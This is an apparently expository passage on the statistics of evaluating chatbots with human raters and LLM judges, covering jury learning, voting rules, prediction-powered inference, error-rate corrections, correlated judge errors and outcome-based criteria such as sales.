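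Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters, and 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the standard model's. Some of those differences may have come from the prediction model, which changed along with the mix of raters. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of raters would have separated the two effects.

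After predicting each juror's views, a system still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose twelve jurors rank three answers. Five rank them A, B, C, four rank them C, B, A, and three rank them B, C, A. A wins if the rule counts only first choices. C wins if the rule eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, B, and transfers its votes, because C then beats A by seven to five. B wins if the winner must beat each rival head to head. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) tested several such rules on juries of personalised reward models and found that both the rule and the jury's make-up could substantially affect the outcome. The raters were simulated, but the difficulty is general because no voting rule has every desirable property.

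### The objection that faithful models preserve prejudice

A model that predicts each rater accurately will also predict their mistakes and prejudices. If a rater thinks any post in African American English is aggressive, the model will predict that he votes against every such post on any jury that includes him, even posts he never saw. Gordon and colleagues accept this, writing that if someone selects racist jurors, "the resulting model will be racist."

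Gordon and colleagues reply that a standard model also has jurors, namely whoever happened to label its data, and nobody can see how much a prejudiced rater influenced it. With a jury, a developer can choose the members, recruit better ones, publish the jury's make-up and let the people affected object to it. A platform could still use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions, but they insist that the platform remains responsible for them.

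The reply is persuasive about openness, but it relies on somebody recognising the prejudice. Datasets record raters' race and politics, not whether they are fair. The developer could exclude raters whose past labels look prejudiced, but the jury would then depend on the developer's own judgement and lose its independent authority. If the prejudice is common enough, the developer may share it and see nothing to exclude. The reply is also weaker on matters of fact. When raters' answers are used as evidence of the right dose of a medicine, there is no reason to include a model on the jury because it accurately reproduces a rater's mistake.

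### What separate models need, and what they miss

All but the simplest of these methods need data that most developers don't have or don't release. PEBS and jury learning need data showing which ratings came from the same person, and the jury model was trained on ratings from people who had each rated at least 20 comments. The original Community Notes formula used only raters with at least ten ratings and notes with at least five. A typical preference dataset has one choice per pair of answers and doesn't identify the rater. Even when raters are identified, the developer has to repeat some questions to tell unusual views from carelessness.

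Even with better data, the developer would still have to decide whose preferences count and by how much. Max-min training gives priority to the worst-off group, a jury's verdict reflects the choices of whoever picked its members, and Community Notes favours notes that raters on both sides of its axis of disagreement accept. These rules can produce different answers from the same ratings, and nothing in the ratings shows which rule is right.

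The ratings also can't reveal a mistake that all the raters make. Suppose the company models each of its thirty raters separately, and all of them like a confident tone equally. All thirty models will have the same bias, and their agreement will look reassuring. If some raters like confidence more than others, the company can at least see that tone affects the ratings, and it could even extrapolate to an imaginary rater who ignores tone. But the ratings give the company no reason to think that tone should count for nothing, so they can't show that this imaginary rater is the one to follow.

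A view that no rater in the pool holds is even harder to reconstruct. Freedman's system represents each person as a mixture of a few basic preferences learned from the original raters, and research she cites found that about ten comparisons are enough to estimate a newcomer's mixture. So few are enough because the basic preferences stay fixed. If the original raters differed only over how brief and how warm an answer should be, the system will represent a newcomer who wants advice consistent with her religion as someone with a particular taste for brevity and warmth.

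## Calibrating to trusted labels and to evidence raters did not supply

A developer needs evidence from outside the rater pool to find a mistake that all its raters make. Statisticians have good methods for correcting one set of verdicts with a smaller, more trusted set. Developers mostly use these methods to correct LLM judges, with the raters' labels as the trusted set.

### Prediction-powered inference

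Suppose a company wants to know how often its new chatbot beats the old one. An LLM judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and picks the new chatbot in 70 per cent of them. Raters and the judge then both compare another 500 pairs. On these, the raters pick the new chatbot 62 per cent of the time and the judge 71 per cent, so by the raters' standard the judge is 9 points too generous. The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) adds the average difference between raters and judge to the judge's result on the large set:

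$$70 + (62 - 71) = 61$$

The raters' own figure of 62 per cent is also unbiased by their standard, but it is less precise. If the judge and the raters agree on 85 per cent of the labelled pairs, the corrected figure's margin of error is 3.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the raters' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method, sets how much weight the judge gets, so that a poor judge doesn't make the estimate worse. In this example the judge gets about 70 per cent of full weight, which moves the estimate to 61.3 per cent and cuts the margin to 3.2 points.

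Now suppose the raters lean 6 points towards the new chatbot because it sounds more confident, so its true win rate is 55 per cent. Call the true rate θ, the judge's bias b_J and the raters' bias b_H. On average, the correction gives

$$(\theta + b_J) + \left[(\theta + b_H) - (\theta + b_J)\right] = \theta + b_H$$

The method removes the judge's bias but not the raters' bias. The original 95 per cent interval, from 57.6 to 64.4, already excludes the true value, and with ten times as many pairs of both kinds it would narrow to between 59.9 and 62.1. The method guarantees only that such intervals usually contain the value these raters would have produced if they had judged every pair.

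### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far a judge can reduce the need for trusted labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased correction makes n trusted labels worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.46, so the 500 labels could never be worth more than about 930.

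Dorner and colleagues then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the trusted labels is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the score of the model under test, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels the company needs. Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 85 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 15 right ones, so 15 of its 25 rejections are mistakes. Using this judge with 1,000 trusted labels gives only as much precision as 1,500 trusted labels would give without it.

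For yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the saving exceeded this limit only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B, and it was often far smaller. The limit also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four.

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while B scores 85 because it shares only 5.

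Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A company with access to experts could therefore correct its raters' labels the way it corrects the judge's. If experts relabelled a random sample of the pairs and picked the new chatbot 6 points less often than the raters did, the same formula would lower the estimate from 61 per cent to 55. The corrected estimate would still include any bias in the experts' own judgments.

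### When error rates do not carry over

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the estimated accuracy is

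$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60 per cent of the answers from a model that is right half the time. The formula corrects this 60 per cent to the true 50 per cent. Without it, the judge's acceptance rate overstates accuracy for every model that is less than 75 per cent accurate and understates it for every model above that.

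Lee and colleagues also want developers to report an interval that includes the uncertainty in the two error rates. If the company estimates those rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the margin in this example is about 9 points, no matter how many answers the judge has marked. Lee and colleagues use "true accuracy" to mean accuracy as judged by people, and they assume that the raters agree or that some rule settles their disagreements.

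The company can reuse these error rates for a new model only if they depend solely on whether an answer is correct. Suppose two models are each right 60 per cent of the time, but the second writes its wrong answers more persuasively, so the judge rejects 50 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent of the first model's. The judge accepts 66 per cent of the first model's answers and 74 per cent of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60 and 73 per cent, so the correction widens a false gap from 8 points to 13.

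Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a failure of this kind in real data. He measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when marking one small model's answers and 0.38 when marking another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore advises developers to correct a judge's scores only where the labelled sample covers the case, and to report a range of possible values elsewhere.

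Raters' error rates probably vary in the same way, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed factual errors more often in assertive answers. A company that measures its raters' error rate on one chatbot can't safely assume the same rate for a chatbot that gives more assertive answers.

### Items with more than one acceptable rating

These corrections also assume that each item has a single right label. A comment such as "typical lawyer" may be an insult or a joke between colleagues, so a rater could reasonably call it toxic or not. Most rating forms demand one answer, and a judge may settle such cases differently from people without being wrong. Suppose two judges rate 100 comments, of which 60 are clear and 40 are ambiguous in this way:

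| | Clear comments rated correctly | Ambiguous comments rated as the raters chose | Agreement with raters | Reasonable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Judge B | 58 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 68% | 98% |

The usual validation would select judge A, although judge B makes far fewer real mistakes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters tick every option they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using single-answer ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using the paper's method. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, notes that prediction-powered inference and Bradley-Terry rankings also rely on single-answer ratings.

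Better rating forms correct errors in how raters report their views, but they don't remove bias from those views. Raters who all fail to recognise an insult will still all tick only "not toxic".

### Estimating error rates without gold labels

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's estimated error rates when the human labels also contain mistakes. The developer has to know how often the raters are wrong, and the raters' mistakes must be independent of the judge's.

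In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates without trusted labels. As *AGORA* (2026) describes it for LLM judges, each item belongs to an unknown true class, and each judge has some probability of giving each rating to items of each class. The method finds the probabilities that make the observed ratings most likely. It can begin with the majority verdicts, measure how often each judge departs from them, give the more reliable judges more weight and repeat until the results settle.

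With three judges and yes-or-no verdicts, a simple version works by hand. Suppose half the answers are correct and each judge has the same accuracy, a, on correct and incorrect answers. For each pair of judges, let c be the share of answers on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent given the true label, then c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and so

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

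Three judges who are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time have pairwise c values of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Without anyone labelling the correct answers, the formula gives 0.64 for the first judge, and the square root, 0.8, corresponds to an accuracy of 90 per cent.

Now suppose that tone misleads judges 1 and 2 on the same 20 per cent of answers. Each also reverses its verdict by accident on 5 per cent. Judge 3 ignores tone but reverses its verdict by accident on 10 per cent of answers. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 90.5 per cent of answers, but each agrees with judge 3 on only 71.6 per cent.

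| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| Estimated accuracy | 95% | 95% | 74% |

The best judge is rated worst because the formula treats the error that judges 1 and 2 share as part of the truth. More answers would only make the wrong estimates more precise. A test of fit would not detect the problem, because the three judges' verdicts fit the model perfectly. Adding a fourth judge that ignores tone would expose it, since that judge would agree with judge 3 more often than the model predicts. The verdicts would then show that the judges form two groups, but not which group is right.

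Hui and Walter published a related method in 1980 for two medical tests given to two populations. The results of two yes-or-no tests give three independent figures per population, or six in all, which is enough to find six unknowns: the rate of disease in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The method requires that the disease be more common in one population, that each test have the same error rates in both, and that the two tests' errors be independent given each patient's true condition. A developer could use easy and hard questions as the two populations, but the judges would probably make more mistakes on the hard ones.

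LLM judges tend to make errors on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than three. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never have happened on even one item if their errors had been independent. Some of those items may have had the wrong gold label, but the judges' verdicts can't show whether they did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten other judges were worth 3.51 independent votes and found no simple explanation for their shared errors in differences of model family, prompt style or training seed.

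### Answer keys, experts and outcomes

The clearest outside evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass tests. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), who built the *JudgeBench* test of correctness, say that earlier tests of judges focused mainly on human preferences. A company can also use checkable tasks to audit its raters, by repeating the earlier test that planted errors in confident and cautious answers. To apply the result to career advice, the company would have to assume that raters respond to tone there as they do in maths.

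Experts can assess responses without an answer key, but they cost more and are hard to bring back for later evaluations. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared language models with expert judgement on executives' decisions, acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Extending the comparison to new models also becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. Experts can also share tastes. For example, a panel of doctors might prefer precise technical wording that most patients would misunderstand.

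Later outcomes, such as sales, depend less directly on anyone's opinion of an answer than ratings do. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores with completed payments on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents pay for help finding partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 60 sales conversations by human agents on seven qualities, and 25 of those conversations had ended in a sale.

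The equally weighted total had a correlation of 0.27 with sales. Two individual qualities had higher correlations, namely how fully the agent drew out the customer's needs (0.37) and how well the agent paced the conversation (0.35). Remembering what the customer had said earlier had almost no correlation with sales (0.02). Giving pacing more weight and memory none raised the total's correlation to 0.35, but the researchers tested these weights on the same 60 conversations and say the weights need to be tested on new data. With so few conversations, the true correlation for the original total could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.49, so it may have scored below the best single quality by chance.

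Their pilot shows how easily an outcome can mislead. In 14 conversations, some handled by human agents and others by an AI agent, higher scores were associated with fewer sales. The human conversations came from completed transactions, while the researchers had picked the AI ones for high engagement. This association largely disappeared in the larger sample, which included only human agents.

A sale is itself a contaminated criterion. It depends partly on the family's income, the price and how keen the parents were before the conversation. Keen parents may also talk more about what they want, so the judge could give the agent credit for the customer's enthusiasm. An agent who exaggerates the chance of finding a partner may sell more. A sale is also a deficient criterion, because it doesn't show whether the son or daughter met anyone suitable. The company might accept these flaws if it only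 wants revenue, but a sale is weak evidence that the conversation served the family.

An outcome with many other causes can still be useful if those causes are unrelated to the bias. In the earlier algebra, the raters' scores ranked a measure that also rewarded a confident tone above one that ignored tone, even though the first had a correlation of 0.63 with true quality and the second 0.82. Suppose sales correlate only 0.3 with quality and tone doesn't affect them. The two measures would then have correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 with sales, which are low but in the right order. The company would need roughly 2,500 conversations to detect the difference reliably. If a confident tone also helps to sell, using sales could rank the wrong measure higher too.

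### Where outside evidence is scarce

Correctness is the easiest quality to check without raters. Tone is much harder, because whether an answer is warm or patronising depends largely on how people respond to it. The best evidence about tone therefore usually comes from a representative sample of the target population.

Serious harm leaves evidence outside the ratings, but such harm is rare and may appear late. Suppose one chatbot's advice leads to a serious injury in one of every 100,000 conversations and another's in two. A company would have to follow more than two million conversations with each chatbot to detect the difference reliably. Audits like those described earlier for reward models can reveal unequal treatment without raters, but people still have to decide when a difference is unfair and which treatment should change.

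A stronger model can supply labels where outside evidence is scarce, but agreement with those labels does not necessarily show agreement with human experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model's labels. All its agents and judges came from one model family, so they could also share blind spots.

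A stronger model may well make fewer factual errors than the raters, and an answer key can show whether it does. Tone and fairness have no answer key, and the labels depend on how the model understands the wording of a criterion. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can convey a criterion to another. The first model labelled texts by a criterion such as "this joke ends with a surprise". The second saw only the labelled texts and wrote down the rule it thought was behind them. The researchers then checked whether that rule produced the same labels on new texts.

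Larger models generally did better, but for 65 of 1,270 criteria, performance levelled off below the researchers' standard, and GPT-5.6 didn't reach it either. These criteria often depended on identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes. The researchers found studies of human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or well on 76 per cent of those. The experiment measures communication between models, so it doesn't show that a strong model's labels are wrong, but it suggests that a written criterion can fail to convey what people mean by it, even to a much stronger model.

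If a company replaces its raters with such a model, the model's bias therefore replaces the raters' bias, b_H, in the formula for prediction-powered inference. The company cannot determine the size of the model's bias from how closely the new labels agree with the judge.

### Bounding a bias with several flawed criteria

The company may not need to remove a bias if it can show that the bias is too small to change its decision. The new chatbot's corrected win rate is 61 per cent, so it is ahead unless the raters' bias towards it exceeds 11 points. Allowing for sampling error, the lower end of the interval is 57.6 per cent, which reduces that margin to 7.6 points. If tests with planted errors show a bias of no more than 6 points, and the raters behave similarly on ordinary questions, the new chatbot is still better.

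Two criteria biased in opposite directions can narrow the range further. Suppose experts prefer the new chatbot in only 53 per cent of pairs. If the company has good evidence that raters favour it for its confident tone and that experts mark it down for avoiding technical terms, the true figure lies between 53 and 61 per cent, apart from sampling error. If the experts also like a confident tone, the true figure may be below both. The company therefore has to establish the direction of each bias separately, for instance by showing both groups the same answers with the tone or vocabulary changed.

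If the company doesn't know the direction, the bounds are much wider. Dorner and colleagues show that a source agreeing with the truth on 90 per cent of items can still put a model's score 10 points too high or too low. Two models would have to be more than 20 points apart for such a source to rank them with certainty. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so a source would need to agree with the truth more than 99 per cent of the time to rank them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) similarly finds that verdicts from a panel of language models yield only a range of possible values if their errors aren't assumed to be independent.

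Averaging the criteria wouldn't solve the problem, because what they have in common may not be quality. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind many benchmark scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. In the matchmaking example, a confident promise of success might raise human ratings, an LLM judge's scores and sales. Refund requests six months later would be better to add than a second judge, because a promise that wins a sale could also lead to a refund request.
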